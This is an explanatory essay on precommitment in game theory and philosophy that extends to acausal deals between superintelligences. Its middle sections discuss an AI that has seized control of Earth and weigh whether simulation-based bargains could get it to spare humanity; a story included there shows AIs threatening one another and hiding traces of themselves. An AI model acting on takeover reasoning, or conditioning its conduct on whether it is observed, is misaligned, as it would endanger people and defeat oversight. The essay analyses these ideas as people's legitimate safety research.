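# Precommitment: which powerful agents can bind themselves to a plan, and whether cooperation depends on it

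## What precommitment is, and why a promise can fail between rational agents

Precommitment is an act or decision that fixes an agent's later choice, so that the agent follows its plan even when departing from it would then be better for it. A person who signs an enforceable contract precommits, and so does a general who burns the bridge behind his own army. The modern idea comes from two economics papers of 1956, and philosophers, military strategists and AI researchers have since taken it up. It explains how an agent can do better by having fewer options.

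Suppose a farmer's corn is ripe today and she cannot harvest it alone. With her neighbour's help she would save a crop worth 6 to her, but the effort would leave him 2 worse off, in units of whatever the two care about. She has no money until she sells the corn, so she offers to pay him 4 tomorrow. If he helps and she pays, each ends up 2 better off than if they had done nothing. If he helps and she does not pay, she is 6 better off and he is 2 worse off.

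Tomorrow the farmer will have the corn in her barn and will choose between paying, which leaves her with 2, and not paying, which leaves her with 6. That is her moment of temptation, the later point at which breaking the plan would benefit her. We assume for now that the two will never deal again, that no court will enforce the debt, and that the numbers already include whatever the farmer's honour is worth to her, so she will not pay. The neighbour can work this out today. Helping would leave him 2 worse off than staying at home, so he stays at home and the corn rots. Both get 0, though each would have had 2 if he had helped and she had paid.

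The neighbour is using backward induction, which means working out rational play by starting from the last move and reasoning back to the first. He considers what the farmer will choose tomorrow, when she already has what she wanted from him. He can reason this way even if he believes her offer is sincere.

David Hume's *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if they helped each other in turn. But neither has any kindness for the other or expects any gratitude, so neither helps, and both lose their harvests.

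Suppose the farmer now leaves her plough with the blacksmith and forfeits it if she fails to pay. The plough is worth 5 to her, so not paying would leave her with 6 − 5 = 1, while paying would leave her with 2. She will therefore pay tomorrow, and the neighbour sees this and helps. The plough is a commitment device, which is something outside the will that holds an agent to its plan by removing an option or attaching a penalty to it. Any forfeit worth more than 4 to her would work, because she would gain 4 by cheating. Her promise is now credible, meaning that others have good reason to believe she will keep it.

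The farmer puts her own property at risk, and this raises her payoff from 0 to 2. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) draw the same point from Hume, that the person who carries the obligation benefits because it gets her the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives another example, in which two poachers plan to take an antelope. One will drive the animal towards the other, who waits with the gun and the truck and could leave with the whole trophy. So the first poacher fits the truck with an alarm that only he can switch off. The man with the truck wants the alarm, because without it his partner would never agree to the hunt.

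### Empty threats

The neighbour might try to do without the plough by threatening to wreck the farmer's barn if she does not pay. Wrecking it would lower her payoff by 5 and, because of the trouble involved, his by 1. If she believes him, she pays, because paying leaves her with 2 and refusing leaves her with 6 − 5 = 1. He helps, and he never has to touch the barn. This is a Nash equilibrium, the basic idea of a stable outcome in game theory, because neither of them could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

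But she has no reason to believe him, because once she has refused to pay, he is already down 2, and wrecking the barn would put him down 3. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat like this because the definition doesn't require a threat to be worth carrying out at points that play never reaches. Game theorists therefore often use a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point of the game. This rules out empty threats and promises. Without a commitment device, the farm game has only one such equilibrium, and in it the corn rots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the general lesson that players who want the better outcome have to change the structure of the game, as leaving the plough with the blacksmith does.

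### When both sides face the temptation

In the prisoner's dilemma both parties can gain by cheating, whereas on the farm only the farmer can. The police are holding two people who committed a robbery together, and they offer each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, each gets five. If both stay silent, each gets two years for a lesser theft, which the police can already prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy scores going free as 4, two years as 3, five years as 2 and ten years as 0. The first number in each cell below is the first prisoner's score.

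| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First confesses** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whether the other stays silent (4 instead of 3) or confesses (2 instead of 0). So both confess and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent. This is the one-shot version, in which the players meet only once.

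The prisoners would still confess if they could talk to each other, though people often suppose that talking would solve the problem. A prisoner who expects the other to keep an agreement to stay silent does better by confessing. Letting one prisoner see the other's choice first does not help either. If the first stays silent, the second will confess to get 4 rather than 3, and the first foresees this and confesses.

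Promises can also fail between unselfish agents, because the payoffs stand for everything the players care about. Two altruists can face the same payoff table if one wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. This will matter for very powerful agents, whose aims may be generous and still conflict.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling worked through a game with the same structure as the prisoners' dilemma. He observed that if the players take turns, only one of them needs to be able to bind himself. The prisoner who moves second commits to staying silent if the first does, so the first can safely stay silent. If they must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

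The condition in that promise is essential. A prisoner who binds himself to silence no matter what gives his partner a choice between 4 and 3, and can expect ten years in prison. He needs a conditional commitment, which binds him to cooperate only with those who have made a matching commitment.

The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose both prisoners accept a fine for confessing. If the fine is slightly above 1, silence is the best response to silence, but a prisoner who expects the other to confess will still confess, because 2 minus the fine is more than 0. Only a fine above 2 makes silence the better choice whatever the other does. With a smaller fine, cooperation also depends on what each prisoner expects the other to do.

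### Two reasons to bind oneself

The most famous case of self-binding, Ulysses and the Sirens, involves no bargain. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. He expects the song to change what he wants while it lasts.

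*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1956), the other founding paper, opens with those lines from Homer. The economist David Laibson credits Strotz as the first in the profession to formalize a theory of commitment. Strotz asked whether an ordinary person who plans how much to spend and when will stick to the plan if nothing unexpected happens, and he found that in general they will not.

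A chore illustrates the reason. Suppose someone gives full weight to today's effort and benefits, half weight to tomorrow's, and a weight of 0.45 to those of the day after. The chore takes effort valued at −10 tomorrow and brings a benefit valued at 12 the day after. Today it seems worth doing, because −5 + 5.4 = 0.4. Tomorrow the effort will count in full and the benefit at half, for a total of −10 + 6 = −4. The person will then put the chore off, even though they have learned nothing new.

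Strotz proved that plans avoid this problem only when the weight on future dates falls at a constant rate. If λ(*t*) is the weight a person gives to something *t* days away, then λ(*t*) must equal *k*ᵗ for some fixed number *k*. With *k* = 0.9, the chore is worth 0.72 when judged today and 0.8 when judged tomorrow, so the person does it.

Someone who knows that his weights do not behave this way can do one of two things. He can precommit, by removing the later option or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Or he can give up on the best plan and choose the best among those he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz saw precommitment in insurance policies, in savings clubs with poor rates of return, and in his own decision to take a nine-month salary in twelve instalments. He thought the real puzzle was why people do not precommit more. He attributed this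 to uncertainty, since people do not know what they will want or what opportunities will come up. They will also make sacrifices to keep their options open, and every precommitment device restricts those options.

Unlike Ulysses, the farmer has preferences that never change. She always most wants to have the help and keep the money. Ulysses would want the ropes even if nobody ever heard about them, but the farmer gives up her plough only because her neighbour will respond to it. If his help were already certain, she would have no reason to give it up.

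Schelling gave this second reason in a paper on bargaining. His central claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going higher would now cost him more than the house is worth. If the seller can see the bet and has not already committed to a higher price, he can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

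Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, rather than from the book itself, and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. By the time he wrote this, he had turned to Strotz's side of the subject, applying self-commitment to problems of self-management.

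The two reasons can operate together, but better reasoning and a stronger will remove only one of them. An agent with perfectly steady preferences doesn't need Ulysses' ropes. It can still be in the farmer's position, and a neighbour who knows how steady its preferences are will be even more certain that it won't keep its promise.

### Threats, promises and proof

The neighbour threatens to wreck the barn and the farmer promises to pay, but neither will have a reason to follow through when the time comes. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so it can be enormous at no loss to the neighbour, whereas the farmer has to hand over 4 if the promise works. If a threat fails, as Schelling noted, both sides would prefer to undo the commitment, since carrying it out can only hurt them.

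Promises and threats also differ in who may cancel them. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can release the promiser. A threat that its target could cancel would be useless, so the threatener has to be answerable to someone else, or to nobody. Schelling counted being open to a lawsuit as a privilege because he thought the ability to make promises was so valuable. Corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, and without it nobody would lend to them. People without such a device can be in serious trouble. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but the prisoner can't be held to that oath once free.

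Suppose the farmer leaves her plough with the blacksmith in secret. She is bound but gains nothing, because the neighbour still expects her to cheat and stays at home. Suppose instead that she falsely persuades the neighbour that the blacksmith has it. She gets his help and he gets no money, but the next person to hear of such an arrangement will want proof that the blacksmith has the plough. Lasting cooperation requires an agent to be bound and others to know it. The economics lecturer Jason Collins gives the usual requirements in *Strategic moves and commitment*: a commitment has to be observable and irreversible.

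A commitment is harder to make irreversible than it looks, because a third party who helps enforce it may accept payment to undo it. A plough worth 5 to the farmer may be worth only 1 to a blacksmith who does no ploughing. She could refuse to pay the neighbour, buy the plough back for 2, and end up with 4 instead of the 2 she would have had by paying him. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house-buyer's bet, since the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to call it off. The device therefore depends on the blacksmith refusing to sell the plough back, and Schelling imagined institutions whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

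*Pre-Commitment* (Chris_Leong, 2021), an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, separates formal precommitment from effective precommitment. Formal precommitment uses legible acts, such as paying a deposit or rewriting one's own source code. Effective precommitment is just the fact that an agent is going to act in a certain way, which an observer who knew the agent and its surroundings well enough could predict. An agent that others could read that closely might not need a device to commit itself visibly, provided a decision alone can bind it. Philosophers dispute whether it can.

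### The claim under test

The farmer needed a blacksmith to hold the plough, but the most powerful agents may have nobody above them to do this. Yet the cooperation argument seems to need them to make the kind of promise that the farmer could not make alone. According to this argument, a powerful agent cannot be sure that no stronger agent exists, so it should bind itself to spare weaker agents, on the understanding that stronger agents have bound themselves to spare those who do the same. Each would give up what it could take from the weak and gain protection from the strong.

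An agent is tempted to abandon the plan when it has power over a weaker agent and sees no stronger one. If nothing holds it to the plan then, its promise is no better than the farmer's was before she gave up the plough.

Schelling remarked that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that the practical questions are who can commit, how, and whether the other side can understand the commitment. Four more specific questions can be applied to a monarch, a nuclear state or a computer program.

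1. **What is the plan?** Vague terms give everyone a way out, because when the time comes to carry out a costly threat both sides would rather find that it does not apply.
2. **When is the temptation?** The binding has to be in place before that moment and has to outlast it, and the gain from cheating sets how strong it must be.
3. **What holds the agent to the plan?** It may be a court, a forfeit, a lost ability to do otherwise, or the agent's own decision and nothing more.
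4. **How can others tell?** They need evidence of the binding before they rely on it, and often some way to check afterwards that the agent did what it said, which a secret ballot, for one, denies to anyone who buys a vote.

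## Superintelligences that have never met: the argument that the strong should spare the weak

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* presents the cooperation argument as a conversation. More than two billion years ago, a civilization on a dying planet switches on 9-tsiak, an artificial mind whose only goal is to maximize a carefully defined variable, A. Within milliseconds, 9-tsiak works out that it is in danger, because the universe is already 12.8 billion years old and other civilizations have almost certainly built superintelligences, minds far more capable than the species that made them. Even one a few days older would have a lead 9-tsiak could never close, and would probably destroy it as a nuisance and a possible rival.

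9-tsiak cannot contact this older mind, so it models the older mind in a sealed part of its own and bargains with the model. It first threatens to develop weapons that would ruin whole regions of space unless the older mind leaves it some room. The model, which Alexander calls Older Brother, answers that it is scared too. When the oldest superintelligence woke up, it had the same kind of evidence as 9-tsiak, also thought it very unlikely that it was the first, and also spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender.

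Older Brother asks 9-tsiak to imagine two equally advanced civilizations around stars a thousand light years apart. A superintelligence arises at one star and cannot tell whether the other already has one, because the news would take a thousand years to arrive. If both possible minds adopt the rule that the stronger will protect the weaker's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient, each replaces an even chance of annihilation with near-certain survival. The stronger mind might leave the weaker one its own star system, or the two might perform a "values handshake", both rewriting themselves to pursue a mixture of their goals. 9-tsiak accepts the argument and commits to compromise with every superintelligence that has committed to do the same.

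This is an example of acausal trade, in which two agents each do what the other wants because each can predict the other, although nothing passes between them. Alexander's later essay *The Hour I First Believed* explains it with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. Each player sees from the simulation that the other would agree to cooperate and keep the deal, so both cooperate without having to trust each other. But a simulation only reveals whether a player will keep the deal, so it will also show if a player would agree and then cheat.

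Older Brother then asks 9-tsiak to also spare any living species that might one day build a superintelligence, since a mind can't promote its values if somebody destroys its makers first. 9-tsiak refuses, arguing that beings who don't exist have no leverage. So Older Brother threatens that, if it comes to exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that had not committed to spare its makers. 9-tsiak replies that by then Older Brother will safely exist, and "you will have no incentive to carry out such a threat". The neighbour who threatened to wreck the farmer's barn had the same problem. Older Brother answers that it is an algorithm that will carry out the threat anyway, and 9-tsiak gives in. It even promises to hide its engineering works from young species. In the last scene, on Earth in 2114, a man asks the local superintelligence why humans have never seen any trace of aliens. It answers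 that this was its own doing, although it is only sixty years old.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning has six premises and a conclusion.

1. A new superintelligence cannot rule out that a stronger one exists.
2. A stronger one with different goals would destroy it or take what it has, unless it had some reason not to.
3. Every superintelligence starts out in this position, including the one that is in fact the strongest.
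4. Each would gain more from a stronger agent's mercy than it would lose by showing mercy to weaker ones.
5. Each can work out, without any contact, that the others are reasoning in the same way.
6. **Each can bind itself to spare those who spare others, and it stays bound after it learns how strong it is. (This premise needs precommitment.)**
7. Therefore each should bind itself, and the strong will spare the weak.

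Without premise 6, an agent that learned it was the strongest would no longer have a reason to comply. The other premises show only that an agent would like everyone to be bound, even if it had to be bound too.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the usual names for the two standpoints. A strategy is "ex ante optimal" if it is best given the agent's uncertainty at the time of choosing, and "ex post optimal" if it actually leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would. For the strongest agent, sparing the weak may be the best plan ex ante but a pure loss ex post.

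### When sparing pays

Suppose an agent must choose a policy before it knows its rank. Let *p* be the chance that it will meet a stronger agent, *c* what it loses by sparing the weaker agents it meets, and *b* what it gains from being spared. Let *f* be the bound share, the fraction of powerful agents that are actually bound to spare those who spare others.

If the agent spares everyone weaker, it pays *c*. It meets a stronger agent with probability *p*, that agent is bound with probability *f*, and in that case our agent gains *b*. A stronger agent that isn't bound will take what it wants whatever our agent has done. The expected benefit is therefore *p·f·b*, and sparing everyone pays when

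*p·f·b* > *c*.

With *c* = 1, *b* = 2 and *p* = 0.9, the condition becomes 1.8*f* > 1, so *f* must exceed about 0.56. An agent that binds itself gains 0.26 on average if 70% of powerful agents are bound, but loses 0.28 if only 40% are. Either all powerful agents or none may therefore bind themselves, depending on what they expect the others to do.

The condition assumes that a stronger agent can find out how our agent has treated the weak, perhaps from its record. If stronger agents cannot, they will treat merciful and merciless agents alike, and our agent will gain nothing by being merciful.

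Now suppose the agent can also recognise which weaker agents are bound, and spares only those. If the bound share is the same among the weak as among the strong, its cost falls from *c* to *f·c*, while its expected benefit is still *p·f·b*. The condition becomes *p·f·b* > *f·c*. The *f* on each side cancels, leaving

*p·b* > *c*.

With the same numbers, this is 1.8 > 1, which holds however few agents are bound. If only one in a hundred is bound, the agent gives up 0.01 and gains 0.018, whereas sparing everyone would mean giving up 1 for the same gain. A small group of agents that can recognise one another can therefore start cooperating. If agents cannot see each other's commitments, joining is worthwhile only once a majority are bound.

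Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the agent identifies every bound agent but also mistakes one unbound agent in ten for a bound one. It then gives up *f* + 0.1(1 − *f*) by sparing, and gains overall if *f* is above about 0.11.

| What the agent can tell about weaker agents | Whom it spares | Bound share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everyone | Above 0.56 |
| Mistakes one unbound agent in ten for a bound one | Those that seem bound | Above 0.11 |
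| Exactly who is bound | Only the bound | Any above zero |

The cancellation fails if strong agents are bound less often than weak ones. If *f*ₛ is the share of strong agents that are bound and *f*𝓌 is the share of weak agents that are bound, the condition becomes *p·f*ₛ·*b* > *f*𝓌·*c*. With these numbers, *f*ₛ must be more than 0.56 times *f*𝓌.

The terms of the commitments also have to match. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a hypothetical "brand" X that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. Those who bear X need not cooperate with those who bear Y, even if the two brands are otherwise identical. A common ancestor of all the agents would want them to take every brand they could get. Armstrong proposes precommitment as a real way to reach the same cooperation. But superintelligences that arose in different galaxies have no common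 ancestor to coordinate them. A thousand of them could each be bound to a slightly different pact, in which case only one in a thousand would be bound to any given pact.

A policy of sparing only agents that have bound themselves also excludes every creature that cannot do so, which may include a species like ours. The pact in Alexander's story covers such species only because Older Brother separately demands it and backs the demand with a threat.

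### Agents that learn their rank first

For an agent that knows it is the strongest, *p* is zero. The condition then fails for every value of *f*, so the agent will not bind itself and does not count towards the bound share.

An agent may stay out even if it thinks it could meet something stronger. Dividing the first condition by *f·b* shows that joining pays only if *p* is above *c*/(*f·b*). If 80% of powerful agents are bound, and *c* and *b* are still 1 and 2, this threshold is 0.625, so an agent that puts the chance of meeting anything stronger at 60% will decline. The agents that decline are likely to be the strong ones, whose mercy everyone else was counting on. Their absence lowers *f*, which raises the threshold for the rest.

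*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a game called the donation ladder to show how cooperation can unravel until nobody cooperates. Each person on a long list chooses between giving the next person $5 and keeping $2, and nobody can do anything for the person before them. If they all think alike and nobody knows their own position, each should give, because the person before them will probably make the same choice. But if they know their positions, No. 1 sees that nobody can give to her, so she keeps her $2. No. 2 foresees this and keeps his, and so on down the list. This is backward induction applied to a ranking instead of a sequence of moves. Before learning their positions, everyone would have been glad to precommit to giving.

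Oesterheld describes a universe in which civilizations hide, so none knows which is the most powerful. He suggests that preserving this ignorance is one reason to hide. If every civilization advertised its strength, the most powerful would learn that it was dominant and would have no reason to be friendly, unless it had already bound itself.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a superintelligence commits before or after it explores. 9-tsiak commits itself in its first moments, when it has read its databanks but has not yet explored. A superintelligence that explored first might learn enough that it no longer wanted to join. Even then, it would be hard to rule out a more advanced mind, because, as a reader of Alexander's story pointed out, the light from one may not have arrived yet.

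We also can't assume that bound agents do well and must therefore make up a high share of all agents. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* warns against a similar inference about agents whose way of choosing favours acausal cooperation. Such agents may be maximizing expected utility by their own standard, but that doesn't mean they end up with more resources than other agents.

### Objections

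One reader of the story noticed that it seems to assume minds that value each extra star less than the last. An AI that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first would rather have a 50.001% chance of filling the whole universe with paperclips than be sure of filling half. If such an AI gives up one star in the hope of keeping one, it stands to gain only as much as it loses, so *b* equals *c*. Because *p* and *f* are at most 1, *p·f·b* can then never exceed *c*. For a mind with diminishing returns, *b* may be far larger than *c*, because it values its only star far more than one star among a million.

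The best reply is that a deal can create gains as well as redistribute resources. War is wasteful, and Alexander adds that the winner may be left too weak to resist a third party, or the loser may wreck what it cannot keep. He imagines a paperclip-maker with a 60% chance of winning a war against a thumbtack-maker. If both agree to pursue a 60–40 mixture of the two goals, they avoid the war and can use each resource for whichever product it suits. This works well for near equals, but a vastly stronger mind would lose little in a war and needs no partner. The objection therefore still mostly holds in the cases the cooperation argument was designed for.

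Another reader objected to the part about AIs that have not been built yet. Any AI considering the pact already exists, and nothing it does now can undo its creation. It may as well make peace with the AIs it meets and conquer every species that has not built one, which would also prevent new competitors. Defenders answered that the AI may later meet an older one that punishes those who failed to commit. The objector replied that an AI that has been conquering young civilizations may have grown powerful enough to win the war, so the punisher would risk its own destruction for the sake of minds that might never exist. The objection therefore leaves the pact between existing superintelligences intact, but protection for the species that might build new ones depends on a threat that nobody would want to carry out.

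Readers of the story also discussed whether a weak AI, which may seem to have nothing to offer, could at least do damage. They concluded that this depends on military technology. If attack is easier than defence, a weak AI might be able to destroy 99% of a strong one's star systems, and could use that threat to bargain for an equal share. It can only threaten to destroy its own systems if defence is easier.

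Oesterheld argues that the weak don't have to offer anything. On the donation ladder, nobody repays the player who gave to them, and each player's reward comes from higher up. An agent that spared only those who could repay it would have reason to fear that stronger agents, which it could not repay, were adopting the same rule. He thinks an agent can safely exclude only those that don't cooperate on this basis at all, because cooperators know that this rule will never exclude them.

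Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a poor man who approaches a rich one. The poor man says that before God decided which of them would be rich, he resolved to give charity if he was the rich one, provided that the other man would have done the same for him. Both would have liked this arrangement before the decision, but the rich man now knows the outcome and has to give for the sake of a situation that never arose.

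### Would this reasoning make an AI spare humanity?

Some people hope that such reasoning would persuade an AI that had seized control of Earth to leave humans alive. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued against this hope in an essay. David Matolcsi replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that Soares had not addressed the strongest version of the plan.

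Matolcsi's plan depends on worlds in which humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, then settles much of the universe. These humans would run many simulations of societies about to lose control of an AI, and a young AI inside one could not tell that it was in a simulation. If the AI took over but left people free on Earth, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harmed the people, it could expect at best a server to run on.

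An AI that takes over our Earth would then have to wonder whether it was in one of these simulations. Sparing humanity would lose it one planet if its world is real and gain it ten if its world is simulated. If *s* is the probability of being in such a simulation, an AI that maximizes its expected number of planets should spare us when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above 1/11 (about 9%).

The plan works only if the AI binds itself before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. It has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm the humans. As it spreads through space, it will become more confident that its world is real, because simulating so much would be pointless. Matolcsi argues that the restriction will already be in place by then. He admits that making such a lasting change to its own goals might be difficult even for the AI.

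Soares doubted that the successful humans would have enough to trade. He was assuming the view of quantum physics in which history constantly branches and every outcome happens in some branch. If saving us would have taken 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the branches where we survive have only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or about one part in 38 billion trillion. Even with everything they had, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the rest. Civilizations that split off from ours much earlier may have done better, but they would have a huge number of doomed populations to rescue. Other bidders would also compete with them, such as an AI in another branch that offers to make paperclips in exchange for staples. Soares thought it more likely that aliens would buy stored copies of our minds from the AI.

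Matolcsi replied that the people making the offer need not come from branches that split off at the last minute. Quantum chance affects which people are born, so fifty years of it can change a great deal. Matolcsi argued that if it could not shift humanity's odds by more than 2⁻⁷⁵, then no individual's work on AI safety could either, and Soares would do better to work on malaria. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they began fifty years ago, and said that his most extreme figure applied to people who could already see the end coming. This concession removes that figure from the case against the plan, but the other claimants and rival bidders remain, and nobody in the exchange could say how much they would increase the offer required.

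The humans have a commitment problem too. Once they are safe, they may see better uses for ten planets, and commenters pointed out that nothing we do today can bind them. One compared the plan to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi conceded that the commitment could not be truly binding, but he thought an adult might well honour a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his money that way. Another reply was that the AI could still find the deal worth taking if it gave payment only a 50% chance. Its expected reward inside a simulation would then be five planets instead of ten, and *s* would have to be above 1/6.

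The participants also discussed an insurance pool for civilizations that do not yet know whether they will lose control of their AIs, in which the survivors would pay to rescue the others. Soares objected that people don't share a cancer-insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge throat tumour. His opponent answered that the smoker could have joined at ten, before his first cigarette. If every child in a society had a one-in-ten chance of becoming fabulously rich, and each promised a millionth of any such fortune, the pool could buy excellent health care for those who stayed poor.

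Soares answered that a competent civilization can already tell that it is competent, so it would have to ignore what it knows to accept the deal. He also suspected that civilizations like ours tend to fail together, which would leave the pool with many claims and few contributors. His opponent thought that more than one in a thousand would survive even in bad cases, and that this would be plenty. They also disagreed about whether any civilization is still ignorant enough of its own prospects to join. If civilizations can judge their prospects before they join, the pool unravels in the same way as the donation ladder.

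### Versions that lean less on binding

Andrew Critch, who also works on AI safety, thinks that people pay too much attention to bargains with one imagined partner. Civilizations that cannot communicate could instead ask which norms nearly all of them would accept, much as moral philosophers do, and this takes reasoning rather than resource-intensive simulations. He expects respect for boundaries to be among these norms, so that a civilization would seek consent before visiting another's planet. If he is right, many minds could independently arrive at the same simple rule, and mismatched pacts would be less of a problem. But a norm does not bind the strongest agent when nobody can enforce it, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically.

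Oesterheld relies on correlation between decisions. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to her own. She gets more by choosing the $5, whatever the others do. Yet if all twenty choose the $5, they get $5 each, whereas if they all give, they get $38 each. If she knows that the others think about such problems the way she does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too, even though it cannot influence them.

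Theories of rational choice disagree about whether this is a reason to give. Causal decision theory, in its standard form, considers only what an act causes, so it recommends taking the $5. Evidential decision theory also considers what the act indicates about the rest of the world. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory among the theories that recommend cooperating with an identical agent.

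Oesterheld applies the idea to a civilization whose advisers want to seize the resources of a much more primitive one it has found. If stronger civilizations reason the same way as this civilization, its sparing the primitive one is evidence that they will spare this civilization too, even if they never learn what it did. Pretending to be merciful would not help, because it would be evidence that the stronger civilizations were also pretending.

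Cooperation is worthwhile only if the agents' choices are correlated strongly enough. Let *d* be the amount by which an agent's own cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. For two agents who are certain to face each other, Oesterheld derives the condition *b* > *c*/*d*. If each has an 80% chance of matching the other's choice, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. Including the chance of meeting a stronger agent gives *p·d·b* > *c*, which is the earlier condition with *d* in place of *f*. With *p* = 0.9, *d* = 0.6, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the expected benefit of sparing the weak is 1.08, slightly more than the cost. Oesterheld thinks that decisions on Earth are usually not correlated strongly enough for this kind of cooperation.

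Information can also destroy the correlation. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells each participant in Hofstadter's game that nearly all the others will take the $5. A participant's own choice then gives her no further evidence about theirs, so she takes the $5 too. The strongest civilization is in a similar position once it knows that no stronger one has a choice to make. It will keep sparing the weak only if it bound itself beforehand or if it is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looked best before it learned its situation. Older Brother claimed to be this kind of agent, but the only proof it offered 9-tsiak was a reference to a puzzle about a stranded hitchhiker.

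## The toxin puzzle and the stranded hitchhiker: can a rational agent bind itself by deciding to?

The stranded hitchhiker puzzle comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver nearby could take him home, and he offers her a large reward, which he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, he will gain nothing by paying. He knows this and she can tell, so she leaves him in the desert.

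Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, later added numbers to the case. In their version, the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, the man values his life at $1 million, and the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether he will pay. On average, a man who would pay loses $10,990 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while one who wouldn't loses $990,000. The man is tempted not to pay when he reaches the cash machine, because he is already safe and can keep the $1,000 by walking away.

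The hitchhiker is in the farmer's position, but without a blacksmith. If he could guarantee that he will pay just by deciding to, the driver would see it in his face and take him to town.

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that a rational agent can bind itself by deciding to. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire with a vial of toxin that would make a person painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. Suppose he offers it to a woman who would pay $10,000 to avoid such a day. She will receive $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. The money will be in her account before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind and keep it. Her moment of temptation is the afternoon, when drinking would be as bad for her as losing $10,000 and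 would gain her nothing.

The money is harder to win than it first looks, because if she is planning at midnight to pour the toxin away, she doesn't intend to drink it. If she plans to form the intention and drop it after midnight, she has only planned to intend. The billionaire's terms forbid any arrangement to make herself drink, such as hiring a gunman or signing a contract that gives everything she owns to her least favourite political party unless she drinks. They also forbid hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. So as midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and keeps repeating that she will drink it.

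Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million dollars gives the agent a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so on his view she can't form the intention. If an intention were just a command to oneself, she could win the money by giving the command before the deadline. Similarly, nobody can believe that the moon is made of cheese just because someone offers a million dollars for believing it. If he is right, a clear-headed agent can't bind itself merely by deciding to, and the cooperation argument needs some kind of commitment device.

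### Buying a device or sticking to the plan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a general problem behind such cases, which is that each choice in a series can seem to serve a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly. For example, a pianist dining before a performance would like one glass of wine, but two would spoil her playing, so she would rather have none than two. She also knows that after the first glass she will want the second.

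A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning. The sophisticated pianist drinks nothing unless she has an easy commitment device, such as telling the waiter to bring only one glass. The sophisticated hitchhiker would pay any amount below $989,000 for a device that completely convinced the driver, but none is available in the desert. The terms of the toxin puzzle forbid such devices, so the sophisticated chooser gets nothing.

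The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that such an agent accepted losses it could avoid. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) he defended resolute choice, which means following a plan because one adopted it, even when one would choose differently if deciding afresh. The resolute pianist stops after one glass, and the resolute woman drinks the toxin and is $990,000 better off than the sophisticated one. He argued on pragmatic grounds that the resolute agent does better by the same preferences that the sophisticated agent is trying to satisfy.

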